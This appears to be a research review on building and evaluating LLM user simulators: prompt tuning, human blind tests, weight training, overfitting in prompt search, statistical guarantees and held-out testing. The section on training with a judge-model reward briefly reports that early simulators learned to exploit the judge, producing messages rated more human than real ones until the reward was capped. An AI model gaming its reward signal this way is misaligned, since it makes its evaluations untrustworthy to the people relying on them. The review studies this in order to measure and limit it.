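In one retail task, a customer called Yusuf wants to exchange a fleece jacket. The researchers show several versions of him that an optimised program wrote. In one, he is an anxious commuter typing one-handed on the subway. In others, he is a meticulous legal clerk, an irritated retired teacher or a software engineer on his way to a meeting.

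The customers are less varied than they look. The program's template includes a question about how each customer will frustrate the agent's wish for a quick resolution, and it gives each one a piece of information to forget. The clerk and the engineer both have the trait for withholding information switched off, which the program defines as giving every detail in the first message, but their instructions still tell them to hold back their email address. A shop that used these customers would see too few people who paste in everything at once.

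Some of the instructions are caricatures. The commuter opens with "can u hear me its loud in here", although the conversation is typed. The classifier gave the commuter 0.835 and the retired teacher 0.975, but gave the clerk, who writes in full, formal sentences, only 0.25. Some real customers write like the clerk, but the classifier gives that style a low score because untuned simulators use it much more often than real customers do.

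### Blind tests

Human judges who don't know the source of a conversation can notice things that a list of features misses. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, people recruited online read retail transcripts and labelled each customer as human, bot or impossible to tell. After quality checks, which included an obviously artificial conversation, 16 of the 20 judges and 87 conversations remained. The judges labelled simulated customers with tuned prompts as human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for simulated customers with untuned prompts.

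This is strong evidence that tuning removed the most obvious signs of a machine, but weaker evidence that tuned customers behave like real ones. The judges saw no difference between people and tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 customers, even though those customers scored much lower on the classifier (0.657, compared with 0.956 for people) and on alignment (68.3%, compared with 87.8%).

One reason is that each judgement covered a single conversation. A customer who forgets an email address is believable, and a judge cannot tell that far too many customers forget it. The sample was also small. With 87 conversations divided among three sources, the study could easily have missed a ten-point difference between tuned and real customers.

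The classifier's scores correlated with the human judgements at 0.49, which the researchers take as support for their features. Much of the correlation may arise because the classifier and the judges could both pick out the untuned customers. It would be more informative to know whether the classifier agrees with people about which tuned customers are convincing.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test. Each judge read some earlier messages by a real user, then saw two possible next messages and picked the one they thought the user had written. The 360 judges gave 600 judgements for each combination of model and dataset. They picked the message from a small model trained only to imitate human messages in 49% of comparisons on chat data and 41% on Reddit discussions, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the model from the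 user.

People aren't especially good at this task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same choice, matched or beat the human majority vote in most conditions. A blind test with human judges can show that a simulator needs more work, but a simulator that passes may still differ from people in ways that a program can easily measure.

### Other tuned simulators

The finished prompt in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from researchers at Meta, instructs simulated software developers to accept a coding agent's work without objection about 55% of the time, correct a detail about 30% of the time and report a failure about 7% of the time. It also specifies that most messages should have fewer than 20 words, and many should have between one and eight.

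A separate profile describes each developer. The researchers wrote 189 profiles from real users' histories and expanded them to 1,000, keeping only combinations of traits found in a real person. This is a sensible safeguard against inventing people who don't exist. The profiles also offset a weakness of the shared prompt, which would otherwise give every developer the same 55% acceptance rate.

The main evidence that the simulated developers are useful is indirect. The researchers used them to create training conversations for a coding model with four billion weights. When they replaced the tuned prompt with the starting version and dropped the profiles, the trained model's average score on three benchmarks fell from 34.0 to 32.0. On a benchmark of 109 repository tasks, the number it solved reliably fell from 18 to 14. Presenting each task in a single message, with no simulated conversation,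 lowered the average to 28.2.

The two-point difference can't show whether the tuning worked, because the comparison removed the prompt and the profiles together. It also doesn't measure how closely the model's behaviour resembles that of developers. One model, Kimi-K2.6, simulated the developers, judged how well their messages matched the real ones, and rewrote the prompt, so anything it misses about how developers behave would have affected all three steps.

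Nair and colleagues compared their tuned film viewers with the same Llama model before tuning, which shows where the search helped. The first three rows below are entropies, which rise with variety. The other three measure diversity of vocabulary and meaning.

| What they measured | People | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of films mentioned | 10.067 | 7.626 | 9.269 |
| Variety of aspects discussed in reviews | 6.761 | 4.720 | 7.523 |
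| Variety of sentiment in reviews | 1.277 | 1.363 | 1.274 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.188 | 0.394 | 0.235 |
| Diversity of word meanings in requests | 0.581 | 0.605 | 0.779 |
| Diversity of sentence meanings in requests | 0.448 | 0.571 | 0.609 |

Tuning moved four of six measures closer to the human values and two further away. One of those two, the diversity of word meanings, was close to the human value before tuning but far too high afterwards. A seventh measure, the correlation between simulated and real preferences, hardly changed, going from 0.731 to 0.726.

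The wording that the search found may explain little of even the gain in films mentioned, because the researchers had also replaced each viewer's list of past films with a short summary of their taste. With the raw lists, viewers repeated titles from their own histories and the entropy was only 6.415.

Some of the targets were also wrong, so an optimiser model that followed the instructions perfectly would not have matched the human data. The scoring instructions for film lists gave top marks only for an entropy of at least 20, about twice the human figure. For word meanings, the target range was 0.35 to 0.55, which excludes the human value of 0.581.

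In *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation*, the same group (Nair, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tuned prompts together with the arrangement of several model agents that pass work to one another, to predict star ratings on Amazon, Goodreads and Yelp. After training on 30 examples, the average error was 0.257 stars, compared with 0.301 when only the prompts changed. Over ten runs, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Changing only the arrangement of the agents gave an error of 0.456, so most of the benefit probably came from the prompts.

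The system worked out each rating mainly from the sentiment of the review the customer had already written. This is much easier than predicting what somebody will think of a product, so a small error here doesn't mean that the system behaves like a customer. In the study's other task, predicting how many people wear masks in an epidemic, the predictions were compared with another simulation, so the error of 0.0217 measures how well one program can predict another.

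### Training the weights instead

Wang and colleagues changed the model's weights. They began with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it to imitate real messages. In a second stage, the model wrote four possible replies for each point in a conversation, and a larger model compared each with what the user had really said. This judge gave a score s from 1 to 7, with higher scores when it thought the model's reply was more likely to be the human one. The reward was

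reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The formula stops rewarding scores above 5 because early versions learned to write messages that the judge rated more human than real ones. Training also penalised replies much longer or shorter than the user's own.

On chat data, human judges picked the resulting model over the real user 57% of the time, with a margin of error of five points. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time, so the cap had not entirely prevented the problem. On Reddit data, judges picked the model 50% of the time.

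The researchers also tried rewarding replies for making the same points as the user's, adapting an approach from *HumanLM* (2026), which trains a simulator to infer a user's state of mind before writing the reply. Human judges picked this version 50% of the time on chat and 52% on Reddit. The judge model, however, rated it hardly more human than the version trained only to imitate, which suggests that a reply can make the user's points without sounding like the user.

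When prompted, the much larger GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B scored little better for human-likeness than the untrained 8B model. They wrote long, cautious replies that sounded like an assistant's. On Reddit, GPT-5 still did well at covering the user's points, probably because longer replies cover more.

This study does not show that training beats prompt search, because it used GPT-5 and the larger Qwen model only as reference points. Long, cautious replies are also the kind of fault that prompt search corrects early. Persona Policies, for example, cut its simulated customers' messages to about a fifth of their original length. A fair comparison would require tuning a prompt for GPT-5 on the same users and putting both simulators through the same blind test.

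Training also needs much more data than prompt tuning. The chat experiment used data from 1,288 people with at least six conversations each, while the retail prompt search used 222 conversations in total. A shop with a few hundred chat logs can therefore tune a prompt, even without access to its model's weights.

Wang and colleagues trained versions of their model that received the user's earlier messages, a short written summary of the user, or both. The version given only the summary sounded about as human as the others, though its replies matched the content of the real ones less well. A short summary apparently contains most of the information a simulator needs to imitate someone's manner, provided that the model has already learned to write like a user. GPT-5's problem may therefore be less a lack of information about the person than the effect of its training as an assistant.

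### What a prompt may be unable to reach

The clearest sign of a limit comes from an extra experiment in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, which repeated the whole search with sentence embeddings in place of the 19 features. The new classifier's score rose from 0.01 for untuned customers to 0.70 for tuned ones, but the embeddings separated people from every simulator so sharply that no simulator overlapped with the human conversations. The usual coverage score, which measures distances in both directions, was therefore uninformative, so the researchers had to use only the distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one.

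Tuning made the simulated customers very different from those of the untuned simulator, but in the embeddings they were still separate from the real people. Embeddings don't show what the remaining difference is, and a longer search or another model might reduce it. Still, the gap fits the earlier finding that even the best of 24 prompted simulators was much further from real users than two groups of real users were from each other.

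A prompt can easily change behaviour that a person could describe in a sentence, such as writing short messages or leaving out greetings. Getting that behaviour to occur at the right rate is harder. The developer prompt in *Aligning Autoresearch* includes the target rates, but the simulator writes one message at a time and has no record of what it did in other conversations. It therefore can't start objecting more often after accepting the agent's work in 70 cases out of 100. To accept the work 55% of the time, it would have to turn that number in its prompt into matching probabilities for its own words.

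The way that prompt was tuned may even work against the stated rates, because predicting a person can conflict with matching a population. The search rewarded good predictions of individual messages, and when most developers accept the agent's work, acceptance is usually the safest guess. The finished prompt includes an instruction for the simulator to accept reasonable progress when unsure.

A program can avoid the problem by making the random choice itself. Before each turn, it draws "accept" with 55% probability or "correct a detail" with 30% probability, and adds only the result to the prompt. If it draws a correction, the model only has to write a believable one, which is much easier than correcting at the right frequency. The probabilities should depend on the situation, because developers presumably object more often when the agent has made a mistake.

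Variety between people is harder to produce this way. Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents with distinct profiles still converged on a narrow range of behaviour. The four Yusufs described above suggest how this can happen, since they all hold back a detail that the agent asks for. The same instructions surround each profile, and the model's default behaviour fills in whatever the profile leaves open.

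### Whether resemblance makes a simulator useful

A simulator's resemblance to real people matters to developers mainly as a means of building or choosing a better assistant. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tested directly whether tuned simulated customers help to train one. The researchers gave two copies of Gemma-4-31B the same amount of training as customer-service assistants, using successful conversations. One copy learned only from conversations with the standard simulator, while the other also learned from conversations with the tuned customers.

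They first tried both assistants on four kinds of difficult simulated customer from another research group: sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused. On retail tasks, the first assistant succeeded 21.3% of the time on average and the second 25.0%. Most of that gain came from confused customers, where success rose from 27.5% to 40.0%. There was no difference with incoherent or impatient customers.

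Then 36 people held 239 chats with the two assistants, without knowing which was which. The assistant that had trained with tuned customers succeeded in 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other. Participants reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of its chats, compared with 18.6% for the other. It also made about five tool calls per chat instead of eight.

This goes beyond a resemblance test because it measures an effect on real people. Matching all 19 features doesn't guarantee that a simulator is useful for training an assistant, and a simulator could be useful without being realistic. The result is only suggestive, because with roughly 120 chats per assistant, a simple calculation puts the 95% interval for the difference in success at about −5 to +19 percentage points. The paper also reports that the odds of success doubled in a task-by-task comparison of the assistants, but gives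 no interval for that figure.

The set-up may also have favoured the second assistant. At each turn, participants saw two cards suggesting what they might do next, one of which always suggested some resistance, such as doubting the assistant or withholding a detail. Participants typed their own messages and could ignore the cards, but a language model wrote the suggestions, which encouraged the same kind of friction that the tuned customers had been instructed to show. A study with customers who had real orders to return would be a better test.

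Training an assistant with varied simulated customers can help for reasons that have little to do with realism. The paper compares this to robotics, where researchers sometimes train a robot in many randomly altered simulations so that the real world looks like one more variation. If that explains the benefit, exaggerated customers might work as well as accurate ones. Exaggeration is more dangerous when the customers are used to choose between assistants, because it can favour an assistant that handles rare behaviour well and ordinary customers badly.

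Suppose the invented shop is choosing between two assistants. With real customers, assistant X would resolve 64% of requests and assistant Y 58%. An untuned simulator gives 80% and 74%, while a tuned one gives 61% and 63%. The tuned simulator is much closer to the true success rates, but it would lead the shop to buy the worse assistant. The untuned one overestimates both rates by 16 points but still ranks them correctly. Which simulator is more useful depends on whether the shop wants to forecast an assistant's success rate or compare the two assistants.

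Comparisons of this kind need results from people and from simulators on the same assistants. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* cites several studies that made them, including *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether simulated users can reliably replace people in tests of assistants. Together, these studies found that switching simulators can change the ranking of the assistants, and that the results can differ from human judgements. This is a good reason to tune the simulator, but it doesn't show that the most human-like simulator ranks assistants most accurately.

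*ChatBench* (2025) judges user simulators by how well they predict the accuracy that people and an AI system reach when they answer questions together. One simulator uses a prompt that tells the model to write exactly as a real user would, and another is a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 8,538 examples from human conversations. A simulator could do well on this test despite unnatural spelling and punctuation, as long as it asked for the same help and made the same mistakes as people.

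For a tuned prompt, the equivalent test would be to run several assistants with real customers and with simulated customers, tuned and untuned, then compare the assistants' success rates and rankings. None of the studies of tuned prompts described here did this. The shop could run a small version of the test with two or three versions of its own assistant, if it already has real conversations with each. It should include at least one version it knows is bad, because a simulator that doesn't reveal a large difference is unlikely to reveal a small one.

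## Gains that come from chance in picking the best prompt

The customer-service results for Persona Policies came from tasks that the search had never used. Scores measured during the search are less trustworthy, because chance usually raises the winning prompt's score. Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts, each with a true rate of 17% of turns in which simulated customers ask a clarifying question, five points above the human 12%. If each prompt is measured on 200 independent turns, most will show rates between 14% and 20%. But there is about a three in four chance that at least one will show a rate between 11% and 13% and score 99 or more. The shop would keep that prompt, and a second run would probably give about 17%.

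The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, even when each score alone is as likely to be too low as too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### How large the effect is

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the effect. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains, and e the standard deviation of the independent noise in each measurement. On fresh data, the candidate that looks best out of K overstates its gain by an average of

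overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here κ is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

With four candidates, a true spread of 2 points and noise of 8 points, the overstatement is 1.03 × 64 / √68, or about 8 points. The winner looks 8.5 points better than the average candidate but is actually 0.5 points better. The shop would get noise of 8 points by measuring a 12% rate on 16 turns. With 16 times as many turns, the noise falls to 2 points and the overstatement to 1.5. The winner's real advantage also rises to 1.5 points, because the shop picks a good candidate more often.

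A rule that keeps a revision only if it beats the current prompt adds to the bias. If a single revision is really 8 points worse than the current prompt, and the noise is again 8 points, the revision will look better about 16% of the time. In those cases it will appear to gain 4 points on average while actually losing 8.

### What happens in real searches

Hu and Tang measured the effect by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds. In each round the model wrote four versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on the selection set. The tasks were sorting questions by the kind of answer they need (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). The researchers also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items.

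With 16 selection items, the final instruction's score was inflated by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 items. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

In separate runs, the researchers scored every candidate on held-out items, including the rejected ones. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, and the average rewrite was worse. Most changes tested in a long search are therefore harmful, and some are accepted because noise makes them look like improvements.

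The overstatement also appears in established optimisers. The table compares the gain on the selection set with the gain on held-out items, in percentage points.

| Search | Task | Selection items | Gain on selection set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting, from a good instruction | TREC | 16 | 14.8 | −1.5 |
| | TREC | 256 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| GEPA, from one sentence | TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
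| | TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, from a good prompt | TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| | TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, from one sentence | Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| | Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The validation scores that the optimisers use to choose prompts overstated GEPA's gain by up to 26 points and MIPROv2's by up to 7. Agrawal and colleagues measured their published gains for GEPA on separate test sets, so this problem doesn't affect those results.

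GEPA's held-out gain on TREC was about the same when it selected prompts using 16 items as when it used 256. With 16 items, GEPA could validate about ten times as many prompts for the same money, which made up for the noisier choices. A small selection set doesn't always lead to a worse prompt, but it gives a very poor estimate of how good the prompt is.

When a loop accepted a change in its first round with 16 items, the formula predicted that the gain would be overstated by 9.0 points on average, and the actual average was 9.1. Its predictions for single settings were off by as much as several points. GEPA's large overstatements were 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicted, partly because GEPA reuses its validation set throughout the search, while the formula assumes fresh data.

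### Stricter rules didn't help

Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses before their main study, and only the one about inflation was well supported. They expected a larger selection set to produce better instructions. It did on TREC, where the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but not on the maths problems. A loss of accuracy they had seen on Banking77 in earlier runs didn't reappear.

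The other two hypotheses were that stricter acceptance rules would help. One rule, which used a pilot study to estimate how likely a measured gain was to be real, ended 2.1 points below the simple rule of keeping whatever scored best. Another, which picked the winner on half of the selection set and kept it only if it also won on the other half, ended 1.6 points below the simple rule. Both differences could be chance, but neither rule showed any benefit. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level did worse on TREC with 16 items. It rejected so many useful changes that it lost 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with the other.

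A possible explanation is that reusing the same items already makes the search strict. The current instruction's score is partly due to luck on those items, so a new instruction has to beat an inflated score. In a small exploratory test on TREC, the researchers drew new items in every round. The loop then accepted twice as many changes but gained only 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when it reused the items. The test covered only one setting, with three runs for each method, so it's weak evidence, but it suggests that drawing new items in every round doesn't solve the problem.

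Other searches show the same pattern to varying degrees. One in *SPLICE* (2026) gained 5.9 points on the data it used for selection but only 0.1 on the test data. In one run by Giummarra and colleagues, the only edit the optimiser accepted raised the selection score by 0.8 points and lowered the test score by 6.2. But their GEPA result on maths problems looks real. The search gained 6.0 points on its validation set, and chance alone would produce a gain above 4.9 only one time in twenty. The improvement also persisted on the test set.

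Choosing a prompt on a small set of items can still produce a real gain. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose a prompt on 24 tasks. The average score also rose on 500 tasks about different topics, from 0.702 to 0.781, though by less than on the original 24. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), the chosen prompts typically beat the average candidate by 1.7 points on unused data. Choosing the items well also helps. In *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) picked 20 varied items and replaced redundant ones during the search, which at least halved the variation in results compared with the best alternative.

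### How much chance alone would give

Before trusting a gain, a researcher can work out how large a gain chance alone would produce. Marchenko and Somov (2026) did this in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* for 36 prompts that ask a model to detect toxic comments. Optimisers wrote 25 of the prompts, and the other 11 were one-line edits of the starting prompt. Each prompt's score was the model's lowest accuracy across eight groups of comments, such as those mentioning a particular religion.

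The best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points over the starting prompt. To estimate how large a gain chance alone would produce, the researchers resampled the test comments 4,000 times. In each resample, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain, so that no prompt had a real advantage, and recorded the largest gain that remained. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, so the best prompt's actual gain was smaller than expected by chance. On a second task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was 3.8 points, above the 1.4 expected by chance.

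Scoring prompts by their worst group made chance gains about three times as large as scoring them by accuracy on the whole test. Each group contains only part of the data, so its score is noisier, and taking the minimum tends to pick out a group with bad luck. A search that scored simulated customers by their worst feature would probably have the same problem. An average over features should be steadier.

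Marchenko and Somov optimised prompts with Gemma 3 12B, and four of the prompts produced statistically significant gains for the group that had started out worst. When the researchers ran these four on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B, none of the gains carried over, and two of the prompts made results significantly worse on at least one of the new models. Luck can't easily explain these losses, because a lucky gain should shrink towards zero when measured again. The optimisation had probably fitted the prompts to mistakes peculiar to Gemma. The shop should therefore repeat the held-out test whenever it changes the target model. Results in this area are also hard to predict. Of the 18 predictions that the researchers registered in advance, nine failed and only five fully held.

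### What changes when the goal is to match people

Both studies measured accuracy on tasks with right answers, Marchenko and Somov on classification and Hu and Tang on classification and maths. Neither tuned a prompt to match human behaviour, so their figures don't show how much inflation to expect for a user simulator. The winner's curse also applies to user simulators, where the noise has more sources.

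One source of chance is the human sample. Suppose real customers ask a clarifying question in 14% of turns, but the shop's selection set happens to show 12%. A prompt with a true rate of 12% will beat one with a true rate of 14%, however many conversations the shop simulates. This error hardly matters early in the search. If every candidate asks too many questions, it adds two points to every gap and doesn't change the ranking. Near the end, when some candidates are above the target and others below, the error can change which one wins.

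Randomness in the target model's answers also adds noise. Hu and Tang's tests removed this noise, because the model always took the most likely token and the program stored each answer and reused it. But a user simulator produces a different conversation on every run, and their formula predicts a larger winner's curse when candidates have this extra noise. This is the easiest kind of noise to reduce, because doing so takes computing time but no new human data. The shop can rerun its five best prompts on fresh conversations and choose between them on the new scores. It can also estimate its own chance baseline by simulating a few hundred conversations with the starting prompt and drawing many random batches from them. If the best of 50 batches scores four points above the average batch, a search over 50 candidates can easily appear to gain four points without improving anything.

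The resemblance between turns by the same customer also makes a sample worth less than its size suggests. If every conversation has m turns and ρ is the correlation between turns in the same conversation, then

effective number of turns = number of turns / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the earlier population, 80% of customers ask a question in 5% of their turns and 20% ask in 40%, which gives a correlation ρ of about 0.19. In conversations of ten turns, 200 turns therefore give about as much information as 75 independent ones, and the standard error of the 12% question rate rises from 2.3 percentage points to 3.8. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) uses a more cautious rule that needs no estimate of ρ. When all conversations count equally, the rule treats each one as a single item, so these 200 turns count as 20 items.

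When there are many categories, a small sample inflates the divergence, as it did when comparing people with people, and this can hide real differences between candidates. Suppose real customers are spread evenly over 500 groups of behaviour, and the shop scores each candidate on 50 simulated conversations. Even a perfect simulator would have a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.53 instead of 0, because 50 conversations can cover at most 50 groups. A simulator that produces only a fifth of the groups has a true divergence of 0.42 but would score about 0.55. The small sample shrinks the difference between the two simulators from 0.42 to about 0.02, which other noise could easily hide. With ten groups instead of 500, the perfect simulator would score about 0.02.

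### What statistics can guarantee

For a score that is the average of n independent items, each between 0 and 1, there is a worst-case limit on the error. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average misses its true value by more than t with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2nt²). With M prompts, the probability that any of their averages misses by that much is at most M times as large. This step is called a union bound. Setting the result equal to δ, the risk of error that the researcher will accept, gives

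t = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

For 50 prompts fixed in advance, 200 items and 95% confidence, the margin t is √(ln(2,000)/400), or about 0.14. All 50 scores, including the winner's, are then within 0.14 of their true values at that confidence level. A single prompt would have a margin of 0.10, so testing 49 more adds only about 0.04. The number of items affects the margin much more than the number of prompts does. Getting the margin for 50 prompts down to 0.02 would take about 9,500 items.

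For a user simulator, the items should be conversations, because turns within a conversation aren't independent. The bound applies to the average of each feature, if the features are scaled from 0 to 1, but not directly to a divergence, which isn't an average over conversations. With 19 features and 50 prompts there are 950 averages, and the margin that covers them all is 0.16. The human averages have their own sampling error, which the margin doesn't include.

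Most prompt searches violate the condition that the prompts be fixed in advance. An optimiser model writes its thirtieth prompt after receiving the scores of the first 29, so the wording depends on chance features of the selection set. The union bound must therefore cover every prompt the search might have produced with different data, which is far more than 50.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how to count these possibilities. If all the information the search has received from the data fits into b bits, it can take at most 2^b different values, and 2^b can replace M. Suppose a search runs for 70 rounds and receives a whole-number score from 0 to 100 each time. That is about 466 bits, and with 200 items the margin is 0.90, which is useless. If the search received only whether each candidate had beaten the best so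 far, that would be 70 bits and the margin would be 0.36. Detailed feedback makes an optimiser model better at revising prompts, but it also gives the search more ways to fit the noise.

Real errors are usually much smaller than these limits. Li and Long picked the best of 64 prompts on 64 bank queries. The theoretical limit on average inflation was 0.180, but they observed 0.023 with one model and 0.028 with another. Prompts for the same task make many of the same mistakes, and some are better than others, so luck has less effect than in the worst case. But their 64 prompts were fixed in advance. An adaptive search on a tiny set can inflate scores much more, as GEPA's overstatement of 26 points shows.

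Li and Long also show how to account for selection in a search with several stages. Each choice among M options, in any round, adds at most ln M to a running total. Narrowing a long list to a shortlist also counts if the researcher uses the selection data to do it. Scoring on data that no earlier step has used adds nothing.

### Bounds that allow any search

PAC-Bayes bounds don't require a fixed list of candidate prompts. Before using the data, the researcher assigns a prior probability to every possible prompt. The bound then covers all prompts at once, including whichever one an adaptive search chooses, but the margin is wider for prompts with a low prior probability.

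Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, used a language model to supply these probabilities, so ordinary phrases get narrower margins than strange ones. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ measured error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

For prompts that classify images from the large ImageNet dataset, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 31.9%. The error on test images was 25.6%, so the bound was unusually tight for this kind of theory. With only 20 images per class from the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the guarantee was 63.4% and the test error was 13.8%.

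Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to get tighter upper bounds on error from small samples. They gave the language model a short description of the task, hate speech detection, before asking how probable each prompt was. With 150 to 300 examples, their best bound was 46.8%, while the test error was 11.2%. The search that produced this result minimised the bound itself and found the prompt "Is this hate speech?" A much longer prompt, tuned for accuracy alone, had a test error of 14.1% and a bound above 100%. The difference in test error could be chance, but there was no sign that the extra wording helped.

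These results help explain why short prompts seldom overfit badly, but they give no useful guarantee for a typical user simulator. Suppose the simulator's prompt has 200 tokens and the language model gives each a probability of about 14%. Each token then adds about 2 to ln(1/P), for a total of about 400. With 200 conversations, the margin is more than 1, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 21,000 conversations. The program that writes personas in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* is even longer than this prompt.

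Choosing prompts at random can also tighten a guarantee. Li and Long drew a prompt for each query, with higher probabilities for prompts that had scored well, instead of always using the top scorer. With 64 queries, this cut the penalty for selection from 4.16 to about 1.3 and barely changed the accuracy. A prompt mixture might benefit similarly because it doesn't rely on one lucky prompt. However, the guarantee covers only the average score of the individual prompts, not how well the mixture as a whole matches a population.

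### A held-out set, used once

Held-out data avoids most of these difficulties. If the search never had access to it, the winner is a single prompt fixed in advance, and the simple bound with M = 1 applies again. Hu and Tang tested a small version of this remedy by scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the search had never used for selection. For loops with 16 selection items, this removed an average bias of 10.8 points from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so a held-out score reported without its uncertainty can also mislead.

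The shop should split its logs by customer before the search begins, because someone who contacted it twice could otherwise end up in both the search data and the held-out data. After the search, it should simulate fresh conversations with both the winning prompt and the starting prompt, then compare each set with the held-out customers. If it reused the simulated conversations that led it to pick the winner, the result would still include some of the gain that came from chance.

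Suppose 100 held-out customers with ten turns each ask questions in 12% of turns, and 100 simulated customers ask them in 13%. If customers vary as much as in the example above, the 95% interval for the gap is about 1 ± 5 percentage points. Simulating 1,000 customers would narrow it to about ± 3.5, and the rest of the uncertainty comes from the human sample. If the shop measures a divergence, it can get an interval by resampling whole customers, and it should report the human baseline alongside it.

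When there are too few people to make both parts of a split large, the researcher can repeat the whole process on several random splits and average the held-out scores. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares this with other reporting rules. The average describes how well the search procedure usually does, which isn't quite the same as how good the final prompt is.

If the winning prompt disappoints on the held-out set and the shop revises it and tests it there again, the held-out set has become a second selection set. Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout for reusing a held-out set. It checks whether the held-out result agrees with the result on the data used for tuning. If they agree, the researcher is told only that they agree. Otherwise, the researcher gets the held-out result with random noise added. The method can safely answer a huge number of questions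 if the results don't disagree too often, but its guarantees depend on the size of the held-out set. For a shop with a few hundred chats, it is easier to test on new ones as customers keep writing in. Chats that arrive after the search has ended can't have influenced it, so each new batch can serve as a fresh held-out set.

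## Whether the match holds in new settings

Suppose eight people play the dictator game with $20 and give away $6, $6, $7, $7, $8, $8, $9 and $9. The prompt "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" fits these offers well. It also passes a test on held-out offers, because those are between $6 and $9 too. But in a $5 game the same prompt calls for offers of at least $6, which is more than the model has to give. The prompt "You are self-interested but fair" might produce similar offers in the $20 game, and it still makes sense when the stakes change.

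*General Social Agents* uses this example to argue that held-out data from one setting can't show whether a prompt will work in another. The researchers recommend writing candidate prompts that express a theory of why people act as they do, then testing the best-performing one in a different setting from the one used for tuning.

### The 11–20 game

The main test case is a game that the economists Arad and Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels, and both receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

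The obvious request is 20, the largest guaranteed amount. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 will ask for 19 to win the bonus, one who expects 19 will ask for 18, and so on. Economists call these steps levels of reasoning, so asking for 20 is level 0, 19 is level 1 and 18 is level 2. Among 108 students, 32% chose 17, 30% chose 18 and 12% chose 19. Untuned GPT-4o chose 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs.

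The researchers wrote ten prompts, most of them describing a range of levels, and fitted a prompt mixture to the students' choices. A prompt describing someone who varies between levels 1, 2 and 3 received 47% of the weight, and one covering levels 0 to 5 received 34%. Most of the rest went to a prompt to pick low numbers at random. The KL divergence from the students' choices fell from 2.7 to 0.3.

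They then ran the same mixture on two variants that Arad and Rubinstein had also tried with people. In the "costless" variant, a player gets 17 shekels for any request below 20, so asking for much less costs no more than asking for a little less. In the "cycle" variant, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. Unlike in the original game, people chose 19 most often in both variants, 40% of them in the costless variant and 47% in the cycle variant.

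For comparison, the researchers fitted three sets of prompts unrelated to strategic reasoning. The prompts in one set named historical figures, and those in another named Myers-Briggs personality types, which most psychologists regard as pseudoscience. In the third set, each prompt told the model to always pick a particular number.

| Prompts | KL, original game | KL, costless | KL, cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
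| None (untuned GPT-4o) | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Levels of reasoning | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Historical figures | 2.16 | worse than untuned | worse than untuned |
| Myers-Briggs types | 2.36 | worse than untuned | worse than untuned |
| "Always pick N" | 0 | worse than untuned | worse than untuned |

The historical-figure prompts fitted the data poorly even in the original game. The best mixture was 89% Julius Caesar and 11% Confucius, and in the variants both mostly asked for 19. The "always pick N" prompts fitted the original game perfectly, because weighting each prompt by the share of students who chose its number copies the data. They produced the same percentages in the variants, although people had changed their choices.

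KL divergence makes this failure look worse than some other measures would. None of the 108 students asked for 12, so the model never does either with these prompts, but about 4% of people did in the costless variant, and forward KL penalises that omission heavily. The total variation distance between the students' original choices and people's choices is about 0.44 in each variant. For a model that always asked for 19, as the untuned one nearly did, the distance would be 0.60 in one variant and 0.53 in the other. By this measure, copying the students' choices would have been a poor prediction, but better than always asking for 19.

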